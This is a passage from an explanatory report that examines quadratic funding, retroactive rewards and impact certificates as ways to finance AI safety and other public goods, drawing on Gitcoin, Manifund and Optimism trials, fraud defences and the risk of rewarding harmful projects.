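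The other change to the formula sorts donors into groups and rewards agreement between groups. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) found that pairwise discounting fails their formal test of resistance to collusion, and that under another proposal a donation can add nothing to the project's funding. Miller, Weyl and Kanich later designed connection-oriented quadratic funding. For every pair of groups, the formula uses donations from people who belong to just one of the two. A project earns a match only if it has such donors in both groups.

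The organisers must decide what counts as a group. A company could group donors by department, and a city could group them by neighbourhood. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to. Each donor belongs to the group of every project they fund, with a weight equal to the share of their giving that goes to that project.

In the example, every donor supports a single project. C's 100 fake accounts all belong to one group, so C gets no match, but neither does A, because its 100 honest donors also belong to one group. If half of A's donors had also given $1 to B and the other half $1 to C, A would have qualified for a match, because supporters of two different projects would have agreed on it.

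A fraudster can imitate this by giving to other projects too. An earlier version put donors in separate groups if they had supported different sets of projects, so a ring could look diverse by making a few tiny donations. Weighting by amount makes this more expensive, because the ring has to give substantial sums to competing projects.

The new rule also penalises honest donors. One of the eight round managers interviewed by Miller and colleagues complained that people lose influence when they independently reach the same judgement. Four of the managers worried that the rule weakened the incentive to take part, since a donation no longer guarantees an increase in the match. An even stricter early formula gave every project such similar amounts that organisers couldn't see how it favoured the good ones.

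In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, the connection-oriented rule came closer to the best possible result than the original rule, even when the groups poorly predicted who cared about whom. The simulations had one project and potentially unlimited matching money, so they don't show how well the rule divides a fixed pool among competing projects.

### What the formula measures when the beneficiaries don't donate

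The proof that quadratic funding is optimal counts only benefits to donors. If a project also helps people who give nothing, the formula leaves out their benefit and the project gets too little money.

Everyone alive who benefits could in principle take part, because the formula requires only tiny donations from a large group, but those donations can be too small to collect. Suppose the 700 imaginary companies benefit equally from Commec and its full budget of $343,500 is the right one. Each company would give $343,500/700², or about 70 cents, and the pool would pay the rest. If eight billion people benefited equally instead, their donations would total less than a hundredth of a cent. No payment system could collect each person's share, almost nobody would spend time deciding whether to send it, and people who haven't been born can't donate at all.

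In practice, a few people give on behalf of everyone else, so the size of the match depends on how many of them there are and how much they care. Suppose a project benefits only future people. If 100 donors each value that benefit as highly as if it were their own, they will keep giving until the last dollar does only one cent of good. If there are just two donors, and each counts the benefit at a tenth of its value, they will stop while another dollar would still do $5 of good. The project gets the right amount only if the donors' weights add up to one, as they would with 100 donors who each count the benefit at 1% of its value, and nothing in the formula ensures that they do.

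The people a project might harm are usually missing too. Buterin and colleagues consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, with the square roots of their payments subtracted instead of added. Ten objectors giving $1 each against A would cut its ideal total from $10,000 to $8,100. Unlike the S-process, this gives opponents direct influence over the result. But it lets people cut funding for unpopular but harmless projects, and it does nothing for future victims.

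Donations to speculative research mostly reflect donors' beliefs about what would help other people. The formula gives more weight to the number of people who hold a belief than to how much they know. Five specialists who give $100 each to the theorist would produce an ideal total of $2,500. Five hundred people who give $1 each to a better-known project would produce $250,000 from the same $500 in donations.

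Freitas thinks the formula would be a bad fit even if a funder invited only experts to take part. Experts advising a grantmaker aren't buying something for themselves, and they don't usually pay for their recommendations. Their agreement justifies more confidence in a project, but not multiplying its budget by the square of their number. Freitas thinks a voting system would suit them better. A commenter suggested giving each expert a sum to keep or to donate with matching, which would make every recommendation cost something and remove differences in wealth. But the experts would still be giving on behalf of others, so a project's ideal total would depend on how many experts the funder had invited.

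## What happened when quadratic funding was tried?

Most of the evidence on quadratic funding in practice comes from Gitcoin. Its first round, in 2019, offered a matching pool of $25,000 for open-source software, and 200 donors added another $13,000. *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026) traces the matching money since then, although its author drafted it with Claude and asked readers to correct mistakes. The Ethereum Foundation and some small donors paid for the first six pools. Crypto companies and investors then contributed, and by November 2021 the matching fund held about $15 million.

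Gitcoin had distributed most of the money by September 2022, when its fifteenth round paid out $4.4 million and brought the total to $50.8 million. *Gitcoin Platform Evolution*, by Gitcoin's founder Kevin Owocki (2026), puts the total at a little over $64 million by April 2026. That figure covers more than 250 rounds, many of them run by other organisations on Gitcoin's software.

Later rounds were smaller. In November 2023 Gitcoin put $600,000 into three matching pools, and in August 2024 volunteers ran 11 rounds that distributed about $933,000, according to Gitcoin. In October 2025 the donation platform Giveth ran two quadratic rounds for Gitcoin, with these results:

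| | Developer tools and infrastructure | Data and shared standards |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pool | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Projects | 55 | 23 |
| Donors | 1,028 | 328 |
| Donations | 2,361 | 681 |
| Total donated | $29,739 | $6,918 |

### Did matching bring in new money?

Donors gave 52 cents for every dollar in the matching pool in 2019, and 12 cents in October 2025. Gitcoin blames part of the recent fall in donations on having fewer projects. The previous set of rounds had 235 projects and raised $95,278 from donors. Donations per project then rose from about $405 to $470, which supports Gitcoin's explanation. But sponsors supplied eight times as much as donors did, so donors were mostly deciding where the sponsors' money went.

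These comparisons can't show what people would have given without a match, or with an ordinary one. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign donors to quadratic or dollar-for-dollar matching and compare what they gave. Miller and colleagues list earlier research on quadratic funding and related methods, including theory, simulations, a study of Gitcoin's culture, and surveys that used quadratic voting to measure preferences. They don't list a trial of this kind.

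Open Source Observer's *Gitcoin Grants Impact* tried to measure what the money achieved by examining 50 open-source projects that had received significant funding over several rounds. It found seven full-time developers still active for every $1 million in grants since 2019, or 13 for every $1 million in matching money alone. Open Source Observer calls these numbers a likely upper bound. Projects that won repeatedly were probably healthier to begin with, and some of their developers would have stayed anyway, so a fair test would compare them with similar projects that received no grants.

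Running the rounds also costs money. Operations accounted for $125,500 to $170,680, or roughly 10% to 15%, of the matching money requested from Gitcoin for its October 2025 programme. Lightcone Commons charges funders 5% in total for its platform and recommenders. The comparison isn't exact, because Gitcoin's programme included several methods besides quadratic funding.

### Who got the matches

Without a cap, the quadratic funding formula would have given roughly two-thirds of the matching pool in Gitcoin's twelfth round, about $664,000, to ten of the 758 projects. Gitcoin capped each project's match at 2.5% of the $1 million pool, or $25,000, which freed $414,000 for the other projects. These figures are approximate and date from before Gitcoin's fraud team removed suspect accounts.

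Most projects attracted little interest. *Gitcoin Grants Round 1 to 12* found that half the projects in rounds 9 to 12 raised less than about $150 from donors.

A large match could mean that a project was useful to many people or just that many people had heard of it. Miller and colleagues asked eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds what they liked and disliked about the formula. Six said, without being prompted, that it rewarded the most popular projects too much. One said that donors pick projects they know or have a connection to. Another said that donors don't have time to read all the descriptions, so a lot depends on whose name they remember. The sample is small, and Miller and colleagues had designed the replacement formula. However, they chose managers who didn't work for Gitcoin and whom they hadn't spoken to before.

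Publicity can change a project's match quickly. Early in one round, a project to prepare a change to Ethereum's fees had raised about $20,000 but qualified for about $4,000 in matching, because most of the money came from a few wealthy donors. A social media campaign then brought in many small donations, which the formula matches at a much higher rate. The new donors may well have cared about the fee change, but an equally useful project whose team had no followers couldn't have done the same.

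Gitcoin responded by changing the formula to reward agreement between donors who usually support different projects. In the year and a half after this connection-oriented version came out, Gitcoin used it in 89% of its rounds, which distributed just over $4 million. Giveth used it in October 2025, along with a cap of $10,000 per project in the developer round.

There the match no longer followed the number of donors. Human Passport, a tool for checking that an online account belongs to a real person, had 604 donors, more than any other project. Because each project's match was capped at $10,000, it received at most about $17 in matching per donor. EthStaker, a community that helps people run Ethereum's network, received $766 in matching per donor, so under the same cap it had at most 13 donors.

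This answers the complaint about popularity well, but if 13 people can direct almost as much as 604, the result depends heavily on how the formula weighs them, which few donors could work out. The caps also didn't spread the money very evenly. Ten projects reached the limit and took half of the developer pool, while the other 45 shared the remaining $100,000.

### Fake donors

The October 2025 figures show why project owners might be tempted to invent donors. In the developer round, the average donation was about $12.60 and brought in about $85 of matching. An owner who could create a fake account for less than $85 would make a profit if its donation counted like an average one.

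Giveth therefore matched only donations of more than a dollar from donors who had passed an identity check. Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* says donors needed either more than 15 "stamps", which are pieces of evidence that an account belongs to a real person, or a score above 50 from a model that estimates whether it does. The connection-oriented formula also protected against groups of accounts that all fund a single project.

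It's harder to tell how much Sybil attacks distorted Gitcoin's results over the years. A count of rejected accounts misses the most convincing fake accounts and includes some honest people who failed the check. Recalculating every match without the suspect accounts would show how much those accounts changed the results, but using this to estimate the distortion would still depend on the detector being right. The twelfth-round figures have a related weakness, since some of the ten capped projects might have received part of their support from accounts that Gitcoin later removed.

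Gitcoin used a different defence in a separate round for privacy projects in October 2025. Participants cast encrypted votes, which are harder to buy, but someone with many verified accounts could still vote with all of them.

### Why Gitcoin moved away from the method

Gitcoin says it used quadratic funding for its first 23 sets of rounds. In the twenty-fourth, in October 2025, quadratic funding was one of six methods, and Giveth's two quadratic pools made up a sixth of the roughly $1.8 million available. For developer tools, Gitcoin put $200,000 into the quadratic pool and $350,000 into Deep Funding. Deep Funding used prediction markets and about 500 evaluations by 50 people to judge 98 software projects, so those 50 people influenced more money than the 1,028 quadratic funding donors did.

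Reviews written after the October 2025 rounds concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure, and Gitcoin took this as support for using several methods. In the data round, money went mostly to analytics and other tools whose results people can see. By contrast, millions of people may depend on a small library inside another program without knowing its name, so they never think of donating to it.

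Gitcoin also had reasons to change its method that had little to do with the quadratic funding formula. The notes in *Transition Stewards Meetings* list a large team, high spending and weak demand for public goods funding among the problems of the preceding years. Gitcoin closed its main business unit, Grants Lab, in 2025. According to Gitcoin (2025), Owocki wanted to start investing in promising projects instead of only giving them money.

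In 2026 Gitcoin ended the grants programme. Its new plan is an app that helps people find shops, events and volunteer work near home. Gitcoin intends to keep using quadratic funding, but for people outside the crypto industry (Gitcoin, 2026). It planned a round in October for its first test city, but it isn't clear whether that round took place or used the quadratic formula. By late November, members of Gitcoin's forum were discussing a trial of another method, commitment pooling.

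The matching pool held $10.2 million in July 2026, enough to repeat the two quadratic rounds of October 2025 more than 30 times, so a shortage of matching money doesn't explain the pause.

### A trial among effective altruists

The trial closest to AI safety was a $200,000 round that Manifund ran in 2024 for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people in AI safety belong to the movement.

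Manifund gave each participant between $100 and $800 in credits to donate, and used another $100,000 as a matching pool. It asked people to support projects that had helped them in their involvement with the movement. This brought the trial closer to the theory than most, because participants knew firsthand whether a project had benefited them. The credits also removed most of the advantage of being rich. But people could only give the credits away, so when they supported a project they gave up nothing except the chance to support another one.

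Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants. The account from which Manifund paid the matches shows $99,230 going to 54 projects:

| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 |
| Act I, on how groups of AI systems and people interact | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals, a platform against factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute, which trains young people to oppose factory farming | $10,071 |
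| Thrive Philanthropy | $3,133 |
| Median of all 54 | about $480 |

The top four received 64% of the money. In a 2025 round for Ethereum projects, Giveth limited each project to 7% of the pool (*ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up*, 2025). With the same limit here, the top four would have received $28,000 in total, and the other 50 projects could each have received about twice as much as they did.

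Lightcone Infrastructure, Oliver Habryka's organisation, runs LessWrong, an online forum that many effective altruists read. The forum's large audience almost certainly helped Lightcone in a round that asked people what had benefited them. But some of those readers had in fact benefited, so Lightcone's success doesn't show that participants chose on fame alone.

Most AI safety projects received little money. Apart from Lightcone and Act I, ten projects concerned with AI risk shared about $4,100. Among them, the MATS training programme received $1,501 and a fellowship in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) received $575. EA Christian, a community for Christians in effective altruism, received slightly more than MATS. An introductory course on biosecurity received $197.

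Participants might reasonably have thought that MATS already had enough money, since larger funders supported it. The question they answered also favoured groups that had helped many of them over research that might help people later. The results are therefore a poor guide to how they would have judged the research itself.

The sums were small too. Even Lightcone's match would have covered only an eighth of the $200,000 the theorist wants. The entire matching pool would have covered less than half of the smallest budget for Commec, the DNA-screening program.

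One participant, who had $600 to give, spent a couple of enjoyable evenings assessing the projects with a partner, who had been too late to claim any credits. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, the participant's account, praises the round for revealing "a lot of latent wisdom of the crowd". The participant also published notes on most of the projects, which gave other donors more information than the final amounts alone. But people who write up their evaluations are likely to be more careful than the average participant. Manifund doesn't appear to have published its own assessment of the round.

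### The d/acc round that never came

Gitcoin came close to running a larger trial on defensive technology. Gitcoin (2026) planned a single-subject round for the second quarter of 2026, probably on Vitalik Buterin's d/acc. In *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative*, Mathilda DV.eth (2026) then proposed replacing the whole grants programme with a year of d/acc campaigns, starting in May.

Even this plan relied less on the crowd. Organisers would select the entrants, publish their criteria and pay as projects reached milestones. They were considering leaving the decisions to an internal committee, a council of experts, or a vote combined with an expert filter. A reader of the draft noticed that it seemed to set aside only $150,000 in total for matching, compared with more than $1 million for Gitcoin's running costs that year.

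MathildaDV (2026) said in the budget report *Gitcoin DAO* that the launch would happen in the second quarter. By July the target had changed again, to local jobs, mutual aid and physical spaces, according to MathildaDV's next report. None of the d/acc campaigns seems to have run.

The privacy round of October 2025 is probably the closest thing to a d/acc trial that has taken place, since privacy software protects people against surveillance. It had a budget of $150,000 and accepted 93 of 121 applicants. The leading project, dev3pack, received 6.4 of the 35.4 ether raised, or 18%. The round covered education and research as well as software, so its results are weak evidence of how well voters can judge whether a defensive tool works.

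Quadratic funding has also been tried for scientific research, but on a tiny scale. *Gitcoin Grants 23 DeSci Community Round Report* describes a 2025 round that split $5,000 among 21 projects. The average grant was $238, which might cover a small expense but couldn't pay a researcher.

### Can a crowd find what experts miss?

Supporters of quadratic funding can accept that popular projects do well and still argue that a crowd finds good work that experts would overlook. A thousand donors know many more people than one program officer does, and each can bring in a project that no officer has heard of.

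Gitcoin's best evidence for this is Owocki's 2025 estimate that it could have earned 100 to 300 times its money by investing in the standout projects from its earlier rounds instead of making grants. This suggests that some of the projects were worth finding. But the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and Owocki picked the winners in hindsight. It also measures what investors would have earned, which may be very different from what the public gained. An expert panel might also have chosen some of the same projects.

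One former grant recipient and organiser said in the Transition Stewards discussion that they had found similar projects, and work that filled gaps in their own, through Gitcoin. A public list of projects could provide some of that benefit under any funding method, though the prospect of matching money gives teams a reason to join the list.

Act I, an unusual research project, is the most interesting case from Manifund's round. It received almost ten times as much matching money as MATS. This is what the method's supporters hope for if Act I was good work that professional funders had missed, but the critics are right if it simply had an enthusiastic following. The size of the match doesn't show which is true, so someone would have to examine the research.

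A better and fairly cheap test would be to have a panel of experts rank the same projects before a round, without knowing who supported them. Several years later, other experts could compare the projects that the crowd liked and the panel didn't with the panel's own favourites. Until someone does this, the evidence that matching funds go to projects with large audiences is stronger than the evidence that crowds discover hidden talent. The evidence for the first claim comes from the twelfth round's figures and the round managers' experience, while the evidence for the second is mostly individual success stories.

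Owocki now accepts much of the criticism. In the same discussion, he said the known failure of quadratic funding is that it rewards "whoever already has an audience", and that this is the opposite of what's needed to find local work that nobody has noticed. But he didn't want a panel of experts to pick the winners either.

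## How does paying for results after the fact work?

In 2021, Buterin and the Optimism team proposed retroactive funding so that funders wouldn't have to guess which projects would turn out well. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* quotes Buterin's reason: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful".

A surprise reward can't affect which work people choose to do, so the proposal needs a funder who promises in advance to pay for good results. It also needs a body of judges, which Buterin and the Optimism team called the Results Oracle, to decide which results deserve money. Somebody also has to pay for the work in the meantime.

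Sometimes an organisation can wait to be paid until after it has done the work. When refugees from Ukraine began arriving in Berlin in February 2022, the nonprofit ProjectTogether moved resources from its other projects to a new relief alliance without waiting for a grant. Protocol Labs, a company that develops open-source network software, reports that funders paid for this work afterwards, when they could see what it had achieved. But a lone researcher doesn't have other projects to draw on, as ProjectTogether did.

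Waiting to pay also helps only if people learn something in the meantime. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023), which develops records for this kind of funding, prefers grants or milestone payments when judges would know no more afterwards than before. Judges would learn a lot about Commec from a year of use. After five years, they might know whether the theorist's proof is correct, but perhaps not whether it made any AI system safer.

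### Selling the credit for a project

Investors could fund the gap if a successful project gave them something to sell. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed impact certificates, tradable claims on the credit for a project. The theorist would issue a certificate for the two years' work and sell some or all of it to an investor to cover living costs. If the work succeeded, a philanthropist would buy the certificate from whoever held it.

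Philanthropists who use Christiano's scheme treat owning a certificate as having done the work themselves, so they should pay as much for it as they would have paid to make the same work happen. If a theorist sold 60% of the certificate at the start, the money from that sale would work much like a grant, and the 40% they kept would work like a prize.

Buterin and the Optimism team had a similar idea, in which the judges reward a project by buying tokens that represent it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander describes how Buterin would set the price. A funder who values a project at $5 million offers to buy any share of it at that valuation, so someone with 10% can sell for $500,000. According to the EA Forum's wiki, trading the tokens in effect creates a prediction market on how much the judges will pay. Other donors might find the token prices useful, although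 traders are predicting the judges' decision rather than the project's benefit.

Splitting a certificate into shares lets small investors take part, but they may lose their whole investment if a project like Commec doesn't reach the minimum sum it needs. Alexander favours an assurance contract, under which investors pay only if the pledges reach the full amount.

Buyers also need to know what they are buying, and that nobody has already sold the same credit to someone else. Hypercerts, which David Dalrymple presented in March 2022, are an attempt to standardise this. Each one records who did what work and when, which effects it covers and over what period, and what rights the owner has. One for Commec might list IBBIS as the contributor and version 2.0 as the work, and cover all effects from its release onwards.

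A hypercert records who did what work and when, but not how much good it did. In the Hypercerts Foundation's example, it might record that a group protected 200 trees in 2022. The group could claim that the trees removed five tons of carbon dioxide, and an independent auditor could find that some were unhealthy and estimate four tons. Both assessments would refer to the same record, and funders could decide which to believe.

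Owners can split a hypercert, for example to sell the carbon benefits separately from the benefits to wildlife. They can also retire it, which prevents anyone from selling it again. Two hypercerts must never cover the same credit, but the system can't stop people from describing one piece of work in two ways. The foundation planned search tools to help evaluators find such duplicates.

A lawyer told Alexander that impact certificates are unregistered securities in the United States and can legally be sold there only to accredited investors, roughly people who earn over $200,000 a year. The lawyer also said that buying one would never be tax-deductible.

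### What an investor needs

Investors motivated by profit will pay for a project only if the reward makes up for both the risk of failure and the wait. Let C be the project's cost, p its chance of success, t the number of years until the reward arrives, and r the yearly return the investor requires. If the investor owns the whole certificate, the reward R must satisfy

R ≥ C × (1 + r)ᵗ / p.

Dividing by p makes each success pay for the failures. The factor (1 + r)ᵗ is what the money would have grown to elsewhere. Here is the calculation for a research project and a defensive tool when the investor requires 15% a year:

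| | Research project | Defensive tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 60% |
| Years until reward | 5 | 1 |
| Cost divided by chance | $2,000,000 | $166,667 |
| Growth at 15% a year | × 2.01 | × 1.15 |
| Reward needed | about $4.0 million | about $192,000 |

The research needs a reward 21 times as large as the tool's, although both cost the same. The lower odds multiply the required reward by 12, and the four extra years multiply it by 1.75.

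Research with lower odds of success needs a larger reward, but this doesn't raise the funder's average payment per attempt. A funder who promises $4 million for research with a 5% chance of success pays for one attempt in twenty on average, or about $200,000 per attempt. If the chance were 1%, the reward would have to be $20 million, but the funder would pay it only a fifth as often.

Delay does raise the average cost. At 15% a year, the required reward doubles about every five years. The reward would have to be $8.1 million if it took ten years to show that the research was valuable, and $32.7 million if it took twenty.

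The funder could instead make grants at the start. Twenty research grants of $100,000 cost $2 million and produce one success on average. If the funder would otherwise have earned 5% a year on that money, the cost after five years is about $2.6 million, well below the $4.0 million reward. Paying afterwards is cheaper only if investors choose projects better than the funder does. About 7.9% of their research projects would have to succeed instead of 5%, while for the tool the success rate would have to be only 66% instead of 60%.

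Alexander imagines investors who are twice as good as the funder at picking winners, which would be enough for the research project. They might know the researchers personally or understand the field better. But the few people who can judge the theorist's work may not have $100,000 to invest.

Funders would also save time, because they wouldn't have to assess the failures. Impact Markets, a three-person team that ran a small trading platform, argues that a funder who expects 10% of projects to succeed would have only a tenth as many to assess. That should appeal to Coefficient Giving, which is short of grantmakers. Investors would still have to assess the other 90%, at their own expense.

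Investors need to back many projects to have a good chance of funding a success. Someone who backs twenty research projects, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 36% chance that all of them will fail. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, they would need to back 59 projects. Funding each one alone at $100,000 would cost $5.9 million, but buying a $10,000 share in each would cost $590,000.

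The calculation assumes that the researcher keeps none of the certificate. If researchers kept half and could sell it, the reward would have to double to $8.0 million. The larger reward might attract talented people who would otherwise start companies, but it could also make existing work much more expensive. One of Alexander's reviewers mentioned an AI safety researcher whom big foundations might value at $10 million a year, but who earns an ordinary six-figure salary. If certificates let this researcher charge what the work is worth, funders could pay more than ten times as much for the same output.

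Banning researchers from selling their share may not save the money. If everyone knows that a $1 million project will produce $5 million of benefit, the first buyer of the certificate can resell it for nearly $5 million without having added anything. Alexander considers making investors compete to fund the project for the smallest share. One might offer the full $1 million for 25% of the certificate and another for 21%, a share that would sell for $1.05 million. He calls the idea a hack, because the researcher would hold the other 79% but couldn't sell it.

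### Will the funder still pay?

Once the theorist has published a proof, anyone can use it for free. A funder who wants to do as much good as possible then has a reason to break its promise to pay for the proof and spend the money on new work. Investors can predict this, so they may refuse to fund the theorist's work.

Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how it affects vaccines for poor countries. A company spends money on research and factories, and buyers then push the price down because the company can't get that money back. Companies that expect this invest too little. The problem remains even when the buyer is an altruistic donor, as in the formal model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022).

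Doubt about payment has the same effect on an investor as a lower chance of success. If investors think there is a 50% chance that the funder will keep the promise in five years' time, the reward needed for the research doubles to $8.0 million. If they are 95% sure of being paid for the tool a year from now, the reward needed for it rises only from $192,000 to $202,000. Promising more to reassure investors can backfire, because a funder has more reason to break an $8 million promise than a $4 million one.

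One solution is escrow, where the funder gives the money to a third party that may release it only for the agreed purpose. Protocol Labs suggests that a funder could commit to spending $5 million on hypercerts every six months for ten years, or $100 million in total. A legal agreement or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically) could enforce the commitment. But a funder who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most may not want to lock money up for ten years.

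Escrow guarantees that the money exists, but not that the judges will give it to a particular project. Investors also have to share it. Suppose a funder sets aside $1 million and investors put $1 million into the competing projects. On average, the investors break even. If other investors add $9 million, investors get back an average of ten cents on the dollar, even if all the projects are excellent.

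A very rich funder could avoid this by promising to buy every project that is good enough, but investors would then depend on that funder's views. Alexander gives the example of a foundation whose new chief executive buys only two-thirds as many projects. Investors would then need rewards 50% larger, even though the work had not changed. Having many independent buyers would reduce this risk, but AI safety has few large funders.

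A funder can also reassure investors by building a record of paying. It can start by rewarding finished work, then let investors in once others expect the rewards to continue. This takes years, and the early payments go to work that was done without them. Alexander reports a cheaper suggestion, which is for the funder to publish what it would have paid for each project on a long list of past grants.

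Investors need to know how large the reward will be as well as whether it will be paid. Alexander's examples include $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment and $100,000 for a minor one. For a 5% chance of $500,000 in five years, an investor should pay no more than about $12,400 now, so even the larger reward wouldn't finance a $100,000 project unless the chance of success were at least 40%.

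Judges may find it hard to reward successful long shots enough to justify the risk of funding them. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concludes from Optimism's rounds that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more. Investors in long shots depend on judges getting the size of that difference right.

A fixed formula, such as $1,000 for every life saved, would make rewards more predictable. But people then work towards whatever the formula counts. *Public Goods Funding* gives the example of Bitcoin, which pays people for running the computers that secure its network. These payments encourage heavy electricity use, although nobody designed Bitcoin to use as much as possible.

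### Prizes and advance market commitments

Prizes and advance market commitments also pay for results, but the funder specifies the target beforehand. A traditional prize might pay a fixed sum to the first team to meet a published standard. Under an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidise purchases of a product that meets set requirements, so the developer earns more when more people use it. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Companies agreed to charge at most $3.50 a dose and received a share of the fund in proportion to the doses they promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the expected need, could collect $225 million.

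Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the programme, report that it led to the vaccination of more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it. As a rough comparison, vaccination rates in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. But pneumococcal vaccines were already in late trials, so the programme mainly encouraged companies to build factories. The programme is weaker evidence that a distant reward can draw investment into early research, where donors may not be able to describe the product they want.

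### When investors gain from success but don't pay for harm

Paying for results after the fact can make harmful projects attractive to investors. Suppose an investor can spend $1 million on a malaria treatment that has a 75% chance of producing $5 million of benefit and a 25% chance of causing cancers that do $100 million of damage. On average the treatment does more than $20 million of net harm, so a careful charity would refuse to fund it. But the investor has a 75% chance of selling the certificate for $5 million and otherwise loses only the $1 million. The expected payment is $3.75 million, so the project looks excellent to the investor.

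Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, make this argument about impact certificates in general. A certificate for a project that ends in disaster is worth zero, the same as one for a project that did nothing. Investors may therefore pay a high price for a project that everyone expects to do harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about work on existential risks, where a project might publicise dangerous information, run a risky experiment in virology or machine learning, or intensify competition between AI companies.

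An ordinary grant can go wrong in the same way if one funder or S-process recommender misjudges the danger. Certificates add to this risk because investors may back a project even when everyone sees the danger at the start, as long as one funder will pay if it happens to turn out well. Nine cautious funders who refuse to buy the malaria certificate don't deter investors if a tenth will pay $5 million.

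Betting against a harmful project doesn't help either. If the project has a 10% chance of ending well and its certificate would then sell for $1 million, the certificate is worth $100,000 today. Anyone who sells it short for less than that loses money on average, even if they are right that the project is harmful.

The main proposed remedy is for funders to value a project at either its expected value at the start or the value of its actual result, whichever is lower. The malaria treatment had a negative expected value, so nobody would buy its certificate even if it got lucky and succeeded, and investors would have no reason to fund it.

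Applied literally, this rule would also stop investors from funding the theorist. Suppose success would be worth $10 million and has a 5% chance. The expected value at the start is $500,000, which becomes the largest possible reward. A 5% chance of $500,000 is worth $25,000, which doesn't cover the $100,000 cost. A comment on *being an individual alignment grantmaker* defines the rule with this kind of ceiling. The rule would work better as a pass-or-fail test, with the full reward paid to any project that passes and succeeds. Impact Markets' simplest version is closer to this, since it requires the work to look "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky before the action takes place".

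Either version requires funders to work out how dangerous a project looked years earlier. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect hindsight bias to make a lucky success seem safer than it was. They also think some funders will ignore the rule and buy whatever they like. Alexander is more hopeful, because checking for possible harm seems somewhat easier than predicting success. It may be easier for a drug, but people in AI safety still disagree about whether founding some of the leading AI companies was a good idea at the time.

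Commenters on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's argument suggested that investors put up collateral, which they would lose if the judges found that the project had done more harm than good. In the malaria example, the expected profit is $2.75 million and the chance of disaster is 25%, so the collateral would have to exceed $11 million to make the investment unattractive. Requiring that much from everyone would also deter investors from good projects, and traders might move to a platform that required none. Another commenter doubted that traders would move, because charitable funders wouldn't buy certificates there.

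Insurance would let the amount vary with the danger. A project would have to buy a policy that covered all the damage it caused, and a trusted panel would assess that damage afterwards. An insurer would charge at least $25 million to cover a 25% chance of $100 million in damage, so nobody would go ahead with the malaria treatment. A harmless theory project would pay almost nothing. But an insurer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and it has no past cases to help it estimate the risk of an AI disaster.

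A platform's owners can also refuse to list dangerous projects. Impact Markets kept its platform on an ordinary server that it could shut down at any time, and offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to vet certificates. The Hypercerts Foundation can't offer the same protection, because anyone can use the system it designed. It recommends against paying after the fact when a project could do significant harm.

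Impact Markets argues that the danger is real but manageable, because anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already reward reckless work, and long-running prizes don't seem to cause catastrophes routinely. It also argues that few investors are likely to risk large sums in the hope that an unknown buyer will appear. The point about investors is persuasive while the market is small. The record of past prizes is less reassuring, since a single catastrophe in virology or AI could outweigh the good done by every successful project.

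Ofer and Cotton-Barratt add that the people who set up such markets face the same temptation. If a market does a lot of good, its founders could sell certificates for having created it, but if it does harm, they lose little. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore want funders to pay for setting up markets only in advance, and they want nobody to launch one without at least weak agreement among effective altruists. Impact Markets, which had already launched when they published this, offered not to enter its own work in anyone's prize contest if that was the consensus. But it opposed a general ban on such rewards because it was using them to encourage people to find solutions to the market's problems.

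## What have retroactive rewards paid for in practice?

Optimism, a network that handles transactions for Ethereum, ran the largest trial of retroactive funding between 2021 and 2025. It earns fees when people use it, so it gains from free software and services that attract users. After a first round of $1 million, it paid in OP, a token it issues that recipients can sell. It reserved 859 million OP, a fifth of the total supply, for these rewards.

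| Round | What it rewarded | Amount | Voters | Projects paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Early contributions | $1 million | 22 | 58 of 76 |
| 2 (2023) | Core software, tools, education | 10 million OP | 69 | all 195 |
| 3 (2023) | Almost any contribution | 30 million OP | 145 | 501 of 643 |
| 4 (2024) | Apps | 10 million OP | 133 | over 200 of 400 or more |
| 5 (2024) | Core software | 8 million OP | 111 | 79 of about 130 |
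| 6 (2024) | Governance work | 2.4 million OP | 178 | – |
| Season 7 (2025) | Apps and developer tools | about 13 million OP by July | voted on formulas | 200 of 325 (apps only) |

The table draws on Optimism's own reviews, Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* and LamprosDAO's *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, which members of Optimism's community compiled.

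The dollar value of the rewards depends on when recipients sold their tokens. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) values the first four rounds at over $100 million, or about $2 or more per token. At $2, round 3 alone was worth $60 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has given away in any year. By July 2025 a token was worth about 54 cents, so the Season 7 payments came to roughly $7 million. The median reward in round 3, 45,000 OP, would have been worth $90,000 at $2 per token and about $24,000 at 54 cents. Anyone who had financed a project in the hope of a reward would have risked a fall in the token's price as well as the project's failure.

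### Ninety seconds per project

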